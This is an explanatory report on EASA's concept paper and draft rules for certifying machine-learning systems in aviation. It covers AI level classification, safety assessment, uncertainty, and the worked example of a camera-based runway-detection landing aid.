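# EASA's trustworthiness analysis and safety risk mitigation for machine learning in aviation

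## Who wrote the guidance, and the safety process it builds on

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft for the European Union and drafts its aviation safety rules. Since 2018 it has been working on systems that contain a machine-learning model, which those rules were not written for. The behaviour of such a model comes from training on data rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. Industry wants to use these systems for quite different jobs, such as guiding a landing with a camera and a neural network that finds the runway, or looking for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Whoever seeks approval for such a system, whom EASA calls the applicant, has to show that it is safe enough, and the usual ways of showing this only partly work.

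EASA's main guidance on machine learning so far is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024. The levels refer to how much authority the system takes over from the person who uses it. The paper sets numbered objectives and, for many of them, gives an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. Much of the paper is about training and checking the model. The applicant has to analyse the application before this work and may have to add protection against any remaining risk afterwards. Both tasks build on a safety process that aircraft makers were using long before machine learning arrived.

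### Guillaume Soudain and the AI programme

The author named in Issue 02 is Guillaume Soudain, a software certification specialist. According to a biography in *Panel* (Torens and Nagarajan, 2025), printed for a symposium on air mobility, Soudain spent five years developing automatic flight control systems for the European helicopter industry and joined EASA in 2006 as an expert on software and airborne electronics. Soudain began coordinating the software side of certification across the agency in 2014, started leading the AI roadmap in 2018, and became AI Programme Manager in 2022. Soudain also represents EASA in a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, which is writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. The guidance reflects this software background. It treats a badly trained model much as software certification treats a badly written program,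 as the result of development errors that a disciplined process should catch.

Issue 02 is still an agency document. François Triboulet, an air traffic management expert, reviewed it, and EASA's chief engineer, Alain Leroy, approved it. According to Soudain's 2024 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2023 consultation drew 900 comments from 34 organisations, with industry supplying about half the comments.

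Soudain's own presentations are a more limited record, and because they are official slides, it is hard to separate personal opinion from agency policy. They do show which problems Soudain puts first. One slide lists the "statement of concerns" behind the guidance, starting with development assurance frameworks that do not suit machine learning, followed by the difficulty of keeping a specification comprehensive when part of it is contained in the data, and the lack of good guarantees against unintended behaviour. Another slide lists fully autonomous AI as future work only "if considered acceptable" under the European Union's AI Act. Soudain's earlier slides, *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (2020), describe a plan to test the guidelines on real cases, including runway detection with the company Daedalean and trajectory prediction with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

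The statement most clearly Soudain's own is a forecast, made at a conference in Toulouse in October 2024. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported Soudain as saying that the framework made it possible to certify a first system assisting a human operator in 2025. The forecast was about the framework's readiness and does not show that any applicant's system was certified.

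### The four building blocks

EASA divides the applicant's work into four blocks:

- Trustworthiness analysis: the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, its information security and its ethical implications.
- AI assurance: the applicant gathers evidence about the model, including how it learned and whether engineers and accident investigators can make sense of its results.
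- Human factors for AI: the applicant designs the system around the end user, such as a pilot or air traffic controller, and decides what explanations that person gets and when.
- Safety risk mitigation: the applicant deals with the risk left over when nobody can open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for AI assurance and human factors.

Every applicant carries out the trustworthiness analysis in full. It establishes the class of the application and the severity of its possible failures, which determine how deep the work in the other three blocks must go. EASA draws those three blocks with a potentiometer, a type of dial, to show that this depth is adjustable.

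The safety and security assessments in the first block are already compulsory in aviation. EASA maintains that machine learning doesn't change their principles and requires only complementary guidance. If EASA is right, a manufacturer can assess a neural network using a process that its engineers and the authority both know well, but if it is wrong, that familiarity may give them too much confidence in the assessment.

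In Roadmap 1.0, EASA (2020) called the second block "learning assurance" and the third "explainability of AI", and placed the interface between human and AI in the trustworthiness analysis. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) gave the blocks their present form by widening and renaming the second and third blocks. It also split explainability between them, moving explanations for developers and investigators into AI assurance and explanations for the end user into human factors.

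The technical scope grew as well. Roadmap 1.0 had defined AI as any technology that appears to emulate human performance, but concentrated on machine learning. Roadmap 2.0 adopted the draft AI Act's broader definition and added statistical methods, systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge, and mixtures of these. EASA broadened the scope partly because it had noticed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI. Issue 02 is narrower than the roadmap, covering only supervised and unsupervised learning, and only models that the developer freezes before approval.

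### The conventional process, on one function

Two SAE International documents describe how the aircraft industry develops a system and establishes that it is safe. ARP4754 covers development. It explains how to capture requirements and check that they are the right ones, divide functions among systems and then among items of hardware and software, and verify the result. ARP4761 describes the safety analyses done alongside development, such as the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a given accident. The current editions are ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both from December 2023. They help manufacturers satisfy paragraph 25.1309 of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, and AMC 25.1309 sets out acceptable ways of meeting that requirement.

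A simple function shows the steps: telling the pilots the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch and roll.

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. Without considering the equipment, they ask how the function could fail and how that would affect the aircraft. One pilot's display might go blank, and the other pilot would take over and continue the flight with a smaller safety margin. Or both displays might show the same wrong attitude in cloud, with no warning. The crew would have no reason to distrust the displays and could fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Each of these is a failure condition, which the engineers grade by severity. AMC 25.1309 ties each grade to a probability, averaged per flight hour, and the grade also determines the development assurance level (DAL).

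| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ (a reference value; no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, much more work, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
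| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

Level E is for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ partly from past accident rates. Experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these due to failures of aircraft systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

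Misleading attitude on both displays is catastrophic, so the function gets a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and level A, and the engineers look for an architecture that can meet them. If an attitude sensor gives a wrong but believable reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a single sensor feeding both displays would miss the target by a factor of 10,000. It would also break the rule that no single failure may have a catastrophic result. The engineers could instead give each pilot a separate sensor and add a comparator that warns when the two disagree. Ignoring failures of the comparator, the crew would then be misled only if both sensors went wrong in the same hour and in the same way. If the sensors are independent, the probability of this is at most 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

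The result depends on that independence. If one sensor fault in a hundred affects both units, for example through a shared power supply, the probability becomes 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher than the target allows. Under ARP4761, engineers therefore look for common causes of failure as well as multiplying probabilities. The process ends with verification, in which tests show that the equipment meets its requirements and a final safety assessment replaces the early estimates with data on the system as built.

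### Why software gets no failure probability

The multiplication works for parts that wear out or break, because engineers can measure how often they fail. Software does not wear out, but an error in a program is there from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions arise. Two computers running the same program will both produce that result, so adding a second computer does not protect against the error.

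Testing cannot establish software's failure probability at the levels that matter. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours (some 340,000 years) of failure-free operation under conditions that match real flight. The conventional process therefore assigns software no failure probability and requires rigorous development instead. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, the assurance level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them need an independent check. At level A, the tests must show, among other things, that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Engineers accept that sufficiently disciplined development leaves few enough errors, and long experience supports this, but they do not derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from it.

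Machine learning complicates this process in two ways. Torens and Nagarajan point out that in ordinary software, a developer can trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, and back again. A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, and no line of code corresponds to "recognise a runway in haze". Unlike conventional software, a model also has an error rate that developers can measure on test data. They cannot simply enter this rate in the fault tree like a sensor's failure rate, because a network that misreads one image in a thousand is very far from 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, and the measured rate holds only for images like those in the test.

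EASA responds to the loss of traceability with learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must satisfy its requirements at a specified level of performance, and must also generalise and be robust. A model generalises if it performs adequately on data that was not used in its development. The generalisation gap measures any shortfall as the difference between the model's error on the development data and its expected error on new data. For example, a model with 1% error in development and an expected 4% in service has a gap of three percentage points. The focus therefore shifts from the code to the data, which must be correct, complete and representative of actual operation.

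It is unclear how far this can substitute for traceability. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the objectives, and for now it excludes machine learning from the most critical items.

### Where the model sits, and under what conditions it must work

EASA divides an AI-based system into nested parts to define what learning assurance applies to. For example, if a system guides a landing by camera, the whole of it is the AI-based system, including its conventional parts. At least one of its subsystems is an AI-based subsystem, in this case the one that locates the runway. That subsystem contains the AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software items that together support one function of the subsystem. One of those items contains the neural network. The others are conventional and might crop the camera image before it reaches the network and convert the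 network's output into a position.

Conventional practice goes straight from system to item. EASA added the constituent between them because a network is hard to judge apart from the processing around it. For example, a fault in the cropping step can spoil the output of a good model. Existing standards still govern all the conventional parts.

The guidance defines operating conditions at two corresponding levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions the whole system is designed for, such as the weather and the geographical area. Aviation has always recorded such conditions, though less formally than a learning process needs. The operational design domain (ODD) refines them for the constituent. For the landing system, the OD might specify daylight approaches in good visibility, while the ODD would specify the height of the sun, the camera angle and the size of the runway in the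 image. The range for one condition can depend on another. For example, an aircraft far from the runway can be further off the centreline than one about to touch down.

Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect, and operators later monitor incoming data against it during flight. An omission at this stage therefore has serious consequences. If the ODD leaves out wet runways, developers will not collect images of them, and a test set based on the same ODD will not reveal the gap.

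### What standing the documents have

Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes its objectives as usable but neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and does not guarantee that following them will lead to approval. EASA may still invoke the paper through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle a particular question with one applicant. EASA says that by May 2023 it was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single product whose novel features the ordinary specifications do not cover. Anything EASA carries over from a concept paper into a special condition is binding on that applicant.

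EASA is developing general rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the basis and plan four subtasks. The first two produce a common framework and generic means of compliance. The other two adapt the rules of individual domains, first those that the AI Act names and then others such as aerodromes. The list of regulations to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

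The first product of this task was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft for public comment and has no legal force. According to EASA's summary, this one proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the section of the AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, expected a second proposal in 2026, which is to incorporate the generic framework into the regulations of each domain.

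EASA has meanwhile updated the concept paper ahead of the rules. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human end user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and called this issue the last concept paper due under Roadmap 2.0.

Neither track had produced a final text by early September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that comments on the NPA had closed in March, that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that the second proposal was still to come. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed" in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that same week. Issue 02 was then the latest finished edition of the guidance.

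## Describing the application and assigning its AI level

An applicant begins the trustworthiness analysis by describing the system's users, purpose, operating conditions and parts. EASA sets six objectives for this description, CO-01 to CO-06, and the applicant then classifies the system under CL-01. EASA checked that the objectives were practical by trying them on example systems, including Daedalean's camera-based landing aid and an experimental Boeing system that taxis an airliner around an airport while the crew watches.

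### From end users to functions

Under CO-01, the applicant lists the system's end users, their roles and responsibilities, and the training it assumes they have. The list also shows whether each user will cooperate with the system, collaborate with it, or do neither. The main users of Boeing's system are the two pilots. The pilot who would normally steer the aircraft on the ground monitors the system instead. The applicant uses the list again when designing explanations and training, because the right amount of detail depends on the user's expertise.

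For each user, the applicant then identifies goals and high-level tasks (CO-02). In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI-based system share the goal of managing the flight profile, and one high-level task under that goal is to descend the aircraft. The system might control speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot controls attitude and trim. The CO-02 list leaves out these smaller tasks because it covers only the highest level at which the person and system interact. The applicant later uses the list to classify the system, so an entry that is too narrow can lead to the wrong AI level.

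CO-03 concerns the system boundary, which depends on the domain. ARP4761 defines an aircraft system as a combination of related items that perform a function, which excludes the pilot. The EU regulation on air traffic management counts people and procedures as part of the system along with the equipment, so the system includes the controller. An air traffic services provider therefore has to cover both the controller's work and the software in its safety assessment.

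The concept of operations (ConOps), produced under CO-04, combines the users, goals and tasks with the operational domain (OD), known risks and a set of scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of actions taken in response to a triggering event to complete a task. In Boeing's scenario, an airliner has just landed at Seattle-Tacoma, and ground control radios a clearance to taxi to the gate. The system picks out its own flight number, reads the clearance back and plans a route. It moves the aircraft only after the crew confirms the route. EASA also expects scenarios in which the system is not performing properly.

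The ConOps must also divide the tasks between person and system. EASA uses "allocation scheme" for the full range of tasks that either could receive, and "allocation pattern" for who has which tasks at a given moment. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed in cruise but also flaps, thrust and attitude during the climb, so the pattern changes while the scheme stays the same.

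Much of the later work depends on the ConOps. The applicant uses it to classify the system, engineers use it as context for the functional hazard assessment, and developers use it to decide what data to collect. For the landing aid, the OD includes altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. For the operational design domain (ODD) of the AI/ML constituent, Daedalean then added the brightness and contrast of the camera image.

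CO-05 requires a record of how the applicant gathered end users' views and what it did with them. EASA expects user representatives to take part from planning to certification. Boeing consulted a human performance expert and a representative pilot, and turned their input into requirements that it tracks through validation and verification. EASA does not specify how many users are enough.

The applicant breaks down the system only in CO-06, using a functional analysis that divides each function into smaller ones and allocates them to subsystems, constituents and items. EASA divides the landing aid into four functions: detecting a runway, giving guidance to land on it, monitoring the system and exchanging data with the aircraft. The neural network performs only two of their 22 sub-functions. It finds the runway in the image and computes the runway's geometry from a cropped version. The analysis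 thus identifies the items that need learning assurance and lists the functions for engineers to examine in the functional hazard assessment.

Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that models an operation as a set of control loops, for its functional analysis. Boeing's model includes air traffic control and other aircraft, although both are outside the aircraft system as ARP4761 defines it. Including them makes it easier to find hazards that come from a misunderstanding between two parties when no component has failed.

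### How EASA built the scale

The AI level depends on what the system contributes to the high-level task and how much authority the end user keeps. In Issue 02, EASA defines six levels but gives detailed guidance for only the first four.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
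| 1B: human assistance | Supports the user's decision-making | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic actions | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and actions | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and actions | Not applicable |

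The middle column goes back to a paper that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 on how people interact with automation. They divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions, modelled on the stages of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function could have its own degree of automation, from low to high. A European research project, HARVIS, later separated automation that supports a person from automation that performs the function itself. EASA then divided the automatic functions according to how closely a person oversees them:

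- Directed: the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- Supervised: the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions with relative independence. Both keep a shared picture of the situation.
- Safeguarded: the end user can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
- Non-supervised: no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

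EASA gives a system a single level, whereas the original model by Parasuraman and colleagues would describe it by four values, one for each function. EASA's scale is simpler to use but carries less information. Four values easily describe a system that automates action but leaves the decision to a person, but EASA's own examples show that such a system is hard to place on the single scale.

### The rules and the boundaries

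Under CL-01, the applicant classifies the system by the high-level tasks that end users perform with it, excluding tasks that people perform alone and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning. If several levels apply, the applicant assigns the highest, and in case of doubt assumes the higher level. EASA's AI level reflects the most the system can do, so it stays fixed, whereas many automation scales let the level change between phases of flight or after a failure. For example, a virtual co-pilot that only displays information during cruise keeps the level set by its most independent work.

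The landing aid is at Level 1A because it shows the pilot the runway and any deviation from the glide path without suggesting an action. EASA places a radio aid one step higher, at 1B. The aid recognises a frequency in the controller's speech and proposes it to the pilot, who accepts or corrects it. EASA counts even this choice between two options as decision-making.

A system reaches Level 2A when it can carry out decisions or actions automatically. EASA's example is an autoland system that, on reaching decision height, either continues the landing or aborts it and climbs away. The pilot monitors the system throughout and can still abandon the landing if the system decides to continue.

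At Level 2B the system also takes over some authority, shares its assessment of the situation and renegotiates the division of tasks during flight, whereas at 2A the designers set the allocation pattern in advance. EASA found no compelling Level 2 example to illustrate its new guidance, so a task force of its scientific committee invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for airliners with a single pilot. In the test scenario, the autopilot fails on the way into Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot's condition, and can start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or speak to the air traffic controller. The use case is still only an outline, and its statement of expected benefits is copied word for word from the one for the radio aid.

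An operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert is working with a Level 3A system. A Level 2 user can intervene in every decision or action, whereas this operator intervenes only when safety requires it. In Issue 02, Level 3A differs from Level 3B only in whether an end user is present. Soudain's 2024 slides include a possible higher level for autonomous AI, tentatively labelled "Level 3C or 4".

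### How classification goes wrong

An applicant who divides the system into functions that are too small will assign too high a level. In the landing aid, the neural network locates the runway in each image, and no pilot checks this intermediate result. That function alone could look like non-supervised automation (Level 3B), but the system is at Level 1A because, within the task of landing, the function only supplies information to a pilot who decides and acts. EASA explicitly warns against this error, but an applicant could also make the opposite one by defining the task so broadly that it hides an automatic decision. The rule that the highest level applies helps only if somebody has noticed that decision.

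EASA's text is also inconsistent about automatic action. In Section B.5 of Issue 02, the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. In a note to CL-01, however, EASA allows some automatic action at Level 1, depending on the ConOps, and considers such action irrelevant to the level. A few lines later, EASA assigns a system to Level 2A if it automatically carries out a user's decision, such as configuring the aircraft for an approach.

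The radio aid is an example of this gap. In one version, the pilot accepts the frequency and tunes the radio by hand. In another, the system sends the accepted frequency to the radio automatically. EASA classifies both as 1B and adds only that they need different levels of assessment. Under section B.5, the automatic version could not be Level 1, and under the rule for doubtful cases it should be 2A. The 1B classification is more practical for a single radio setting, but EASA offers no test for when an automatic action is large enough to affect the level.

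Boeing's taxi system raises a similar problem about authority, which EASA defines as the ability to decide without the other member's approval. The system reads clearances back to ground control without asking the pilots. The use case acknowledges that this leaves the pilots with partial authority, which fits 2B. It still classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that a system belongs at the level it matches most closely, even if it has one or two features of a higher level.

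That argument contradicts CL-01. It is reasonable for a readback, which repeats an instruction and can be corrected by the crew, but as a general rule it would let applicants disregard the feature that takes authority away from the pilot. The autoland example has the same weakness, since the system decides to land without approval and EASA still treats the pilot as having full authority. At Level 2A, "full authority" seems to mean that the pilot can always override the system, which is weaker than EASA's definition.

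### Level 0 and the later drafts

A program that only sorts sensor data in the background has no obvious place in Issue 02. Level 1 fits poorly because the program assists nobody directly. Level 3B does not fit either because, although the program has no end user, it makes no decisions. By September 2026, EASA had added Level 0, "non-decisional information automation", for systems that acquire and analyse information without direct contact with an end user or any link to decision-making.

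mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of Proposed Issue 03, lists the rest of the scale, Levels 1A to 3B, with essentially the same meanings as before. Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether the system has direct contact with an end user. The level depends on whether a person interacts with the system, who decides, and how much authority the system has.

The draft rules in NPA 2025-07 also classify systems by authority, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and treat the effect on safety as an additional criterion. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the draft as preparation for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. Any ambiguity about where Level 1 ends would therefore matter more in the final rules than in a non-binding paper.

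The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the principle behind the scale. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could appear to grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 1 meets that condition, but Level 2B clearly does not, and Level 2A meets it only if a pilot who can override a decision still counts as the one who made it. The dispute may not become urgent soon, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

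### AI level and criticality

EASA treats the AI level as largely independent of criticality, which the assurance level expresses, and notes that a Level 1A application can be safety-critical. The landing aid, for example, only displays information, but EASA assumes that it can contribute to failure conditions as severe as hazardous, because a pilot may follow wrong guidance close to the ground. Conversely, a system that adjusted the cabin lights by itself could be at Level 2 without endangering anyone.

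In practice the two scales often rise together. If Daedalean connected the landing aid to an autopilot, EASA would expect more severe failure conditions and a new classification, probably Level 2 or higher, even if the neural network stayed the same. The network's output would reach the controls without going through the pilot, who would therefore have less chance to catch an error.

EASA uses both scales to decide which objectives apply, a principle it calls proportionality. Some objectives apply from AI Level 1A upwards, others only from 1B or 2A, and some only at 2B. For each assurance level, EASA also indicates whether the applicant must meet the objective, must meet it with independence, or may decide whether to meet it. An objective that applies only at 2B therefore does not apply to the landing aid, however severe a failure might be. The dispute over Boeing's taxi system has practical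 consequences because classifying the system as 2B would add objectives that a 2A system does not have to meet.

EASA has since extended proportionality to software tools that approved organisations use. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without this check, the organisation should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. Proposed Issue 03 would also take benefits into account. According to mefby, an applicant who demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall could have the assurance level lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

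### The ethics-based assessment

Every applicant must also carry out an ethics-based assessment (ET-01), for which EASA suggests seven headings drawn up by an EU expert group, from human oversight to accountability. The strictest of the specific objectives, ET-02, requires that the system carry no risk of creating over-reliance or emotional attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. EASA considers designs with that potential unacceptable in aviation. It accepts ordinary reliance, which becomes over-reliance when the user can no longer oversee the system, and it expects tests to verify that users can. Few useful assistants could meet the "no risk" standard taken literally, and EASA acknowledges a risk of complacency and over-reliance in its own assessment of the radio aid. The other objectives cover data protection (ET-03), unfair bias that could harm performance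 and safety (ET-04), telling users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their personal data (ET-05), environmental impact (ET-06), the new skills that users need (ET-07) and the old skills they may lose (ET-08). Expectations about lost skills are stricter at Level 2B than at 2A. EASA has been rearranging these objectives for the coming rules. David Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows over-reliance moving to the human factors block, while attachment remains an ethical objective.

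## Assessing safety and security

After classifying the system, the applicant should carry out a safety assessment under objective SA-01 that identifies and addresses any differences that machine learning introduces. EASA wants the risk to people, property and critical infrastructure to be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA likewise wrote that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

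Aircraft makers keep using ARP4754 and ARP4761 for safety assessment, and air traffic service providers keep using the assessment set out in the EU regulation that applies to them. Other providers in air traffic management, such as suppliers of navigation or surveillance data, carry out a "safety support assessment", which shows that a system behaves as specified and only as specified. Aerodromes and several other domains have no existing guidance on initial safety assessment, so EASA plans to develop an AI-specific risk assessment for them under RMT.0742.

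### What SA-01 adds to the usual steps

| Phase | Established steps | Additions for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | List how each function can fail and grade the effects | None, but the ConOps supplies the context |
| Design and validation | Set safety objectives, draft an architecture, allocate assurance levels, derive safety requirements, validate assumptions | Define performance metrics, deal with inputs outside the OD or ODD, classify and mitigate uncertainties, identify the model's failure modes |
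| Verification | Check the finished system against the safety objectives | Check that supposedly independent items do not make the same errors |

The hazard assessment hardly changes for machine learning because engineers carry it out without considering the equipment. They need the additions later, when they have to know how the model can fail and how often.

Developers normally choose performance metrics to compare candidate models. Under SA-01, the metrics must also let the applicant estimate the probability of each failure mode that matters for safety. The applicant must list the failure modes and consider how to detect each one. EASA does not supply such a list, and in 2021 there was little existing work to draw on. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a set of NASA slides by Brat on the draft of Issue 01, listed two questions that NASA's project had not yet started to work on: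 what characterises a machine-learning failure, and how engineers should represent such faults in their models of a system.

If an input falls outside the ODD, other functions in the AI/ML constituent must still deliver the intended behaviour. If it falls outside the OD, the system cannot perform its function and only has to stay safe, for example by alerting the pilot, who then follows a set procedure. In both cases, the system must first recognise that the input is outside the domain. This can be fairly simple for a few sensor values, each with a permitted range, but it is much harder for camera images.

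### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

The applicant lists the sources of uncertainty that affect the constituent and classifies each as aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which in machine learning means that the training data does not adequately cover the ODD, or that the ODD itself is incomplete. More data of the right kind reduces epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty always remains.

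EASA addresses aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in different parts of its guidance. It expects the applicant to minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, assess its effect on the whole system and allow for it conservatively in any calculation. The learning assurance objectives cover epistemic uncertainty.

The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. EASA counts noisy labels and data collection errors as aleatory, although a developer can often remove them by checking the labels again. More seriously, an omission from the operational design domain (ODD), such as wet runways, is epistemic uncertainty, and the probability calculation has no term for it. The reliability of the calculated figure therefore depends on the quality of the work on the ODD and the data.

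### From inputs and outputs to safety requirements

The generalisation gap links two error rates, the in-sample error (on the development data) and the out-of-sample error (expected on new data):

out-of-sample error = in-sample error + generalisation gap

Developers can measure the in-sample error, but they can only estimate the gap or put an upper bound on it. EASA offers a nine-step example of how to get from these quantities to safety requirements. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the steps could look like this:

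1. Describe the network's inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the constituent's failure modes, such as missing a runway, reporting one that is not there, or putting a real one in the wrong place.
3. Choose metrics for these failures and set early thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure mode.
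5. Estimate bounds on the generalisation gap and add corresponding margins to the metrics.
6. Recalculate the probabilities with the margins included.
7. Analyse how later processing changes them. A filter that compares successive images may reject an isolated error.
8. Study the cases with unusually large errors, find out where in the ODD they cluster, and add mitigations or restrict the system's use there.
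9. Derive the safety requirements.

The procedure can be iterative. If the bound in step 5 requires an impractically large margin, developers can constrain the learning process to get a tighter bound, or engineers can change the system's architecture so that it tolerates more errors.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the result depends on step 7. Suppose the network gives a wrong position in 0.2% of images during development and the generalisation gap is 0.1 percentage points, so the out-of-sample error is 0.3% per frame. Suppose also that the filter passes on a wrong position only after three wrong frames in a row. If errors in successive frames are independent, the probability that any three frames are all wrong is 0.003³, or 2.7 in 100 million. If an error always persists once it has begun, the filter blocks no errors and the probability is 0.3%, about 100,000 times higher.

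With a camera, it is more natural to assume that errors persist, because whatever confused the network in one frame, such as low sun or a road that resembles a runway, will probably still be in view a tenth of a second later. Even the favourable figure applies only to three frames, not a flight hour. At ten frames a second, a two-minute approach has 1,200 frames, so the chance of at least one wrong output would be about 3 in 100,000. With one approach per flight hour, that is about 300 times the 10⁻⁷ allowed for a hazardous failure condition on a large aeroplane.

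Step 8 is needed because errors can also be concentrated in particular conditions, which an average doesn't show. Suppose all the errors occur on the 1% of approaches with the sun low behind the runway. The average error rate is still 0.3% per frame, but the rate on those approaches is 30%. Even if errors there are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is 2.7%. Averaged over all approaches, the probability is 2.7 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate.

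### How far a test set can support the estimate

EASA accepts two ways of bounding the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The first derives a bound from the model's complexity, since a more flexible model can fit its training data more closely without learning anything that applies to new data. The second evaluates the model on data held back from training and adds a margin for the limited sample size.

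The evaluation approach needs more test data than it first appears to. If a network gets 16 of 8,100 independent test images wrong (0.2%), standard statistics put the true error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But at ten frames a second, 8,100 frames make only thirteen and a half minutes of video, or about seven approaches, which is too few to show how the network performs on the worst 1% of approaches.

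Brat describes this mistake from NASA's own work on images taken from video. Frames close together in time are nearly identical, so putting some in the training set and others in the test set makes the classifier look much more accurate than it is. To fix this, NASA assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

Brat also questions the bounds' assumption that training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution. The assumption is reasonable for predicting aircraft trajectories, where past and future flights produce large amounts of similar data. Brat considers it unsafe for recognising runways, where it would lead to great overconfidence. NASA instead built a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training data and observed where performance dropped. This gives an idea of how much change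 a network can tolerate, but not how likely it is to meet that change in service.

### The visual landing case

Daedalean's landing aid is EASA's most detailed airborne example. The network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, and people label the training images by marking the four corners of each runway. EASA rates the possible failure conditions as hazardous at worst but gives no failure rate. For the preliminary hazard assessments, it refers to a 2020 report with Daedalean and a 2022 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

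Precision (the share of reported runways that are real) and recall (the share of real runways that the network reports) measure how well the network detects whether a runway is present. For the box drawn around the runway, EASA suggests the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is zero when the boxes match exactly. EASA proposes this metric only for choosing between models. It does not measure how many metres off the centreline the guidance puts the aircraft, which a safety engineer would need to know.

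The project partly closes this gap with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how an error in the network's output changes the calculated position of the aircraft. It also sets requirements for sequences of frames as conditions on the distribution of errors, rather than relying on a single average. A conventional filter then combines successive position estimates. According to EASA, the filter controls the dependence between frames and keeps error probabilities from accumulating exponentially.

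Developers also divided the data by runway and by landing, so that the test set would include runways the network had not seen. Separate groups prepared the training and test data. These precautions address the overconfidence that Brat describes. Still, the case is a demonstration rather than a finished safety assessment. EASA notes that the reports did not explicitly capture and validate a complete set of requirements, which would be central to a real approval.

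### A failure probability for software

The nine steps do not fit easily with the conventional process, which does not assign a failure probability to software. EASA lets the applicant derive a failure probability for a trained network from its measured performance, even though the network also runs as software.

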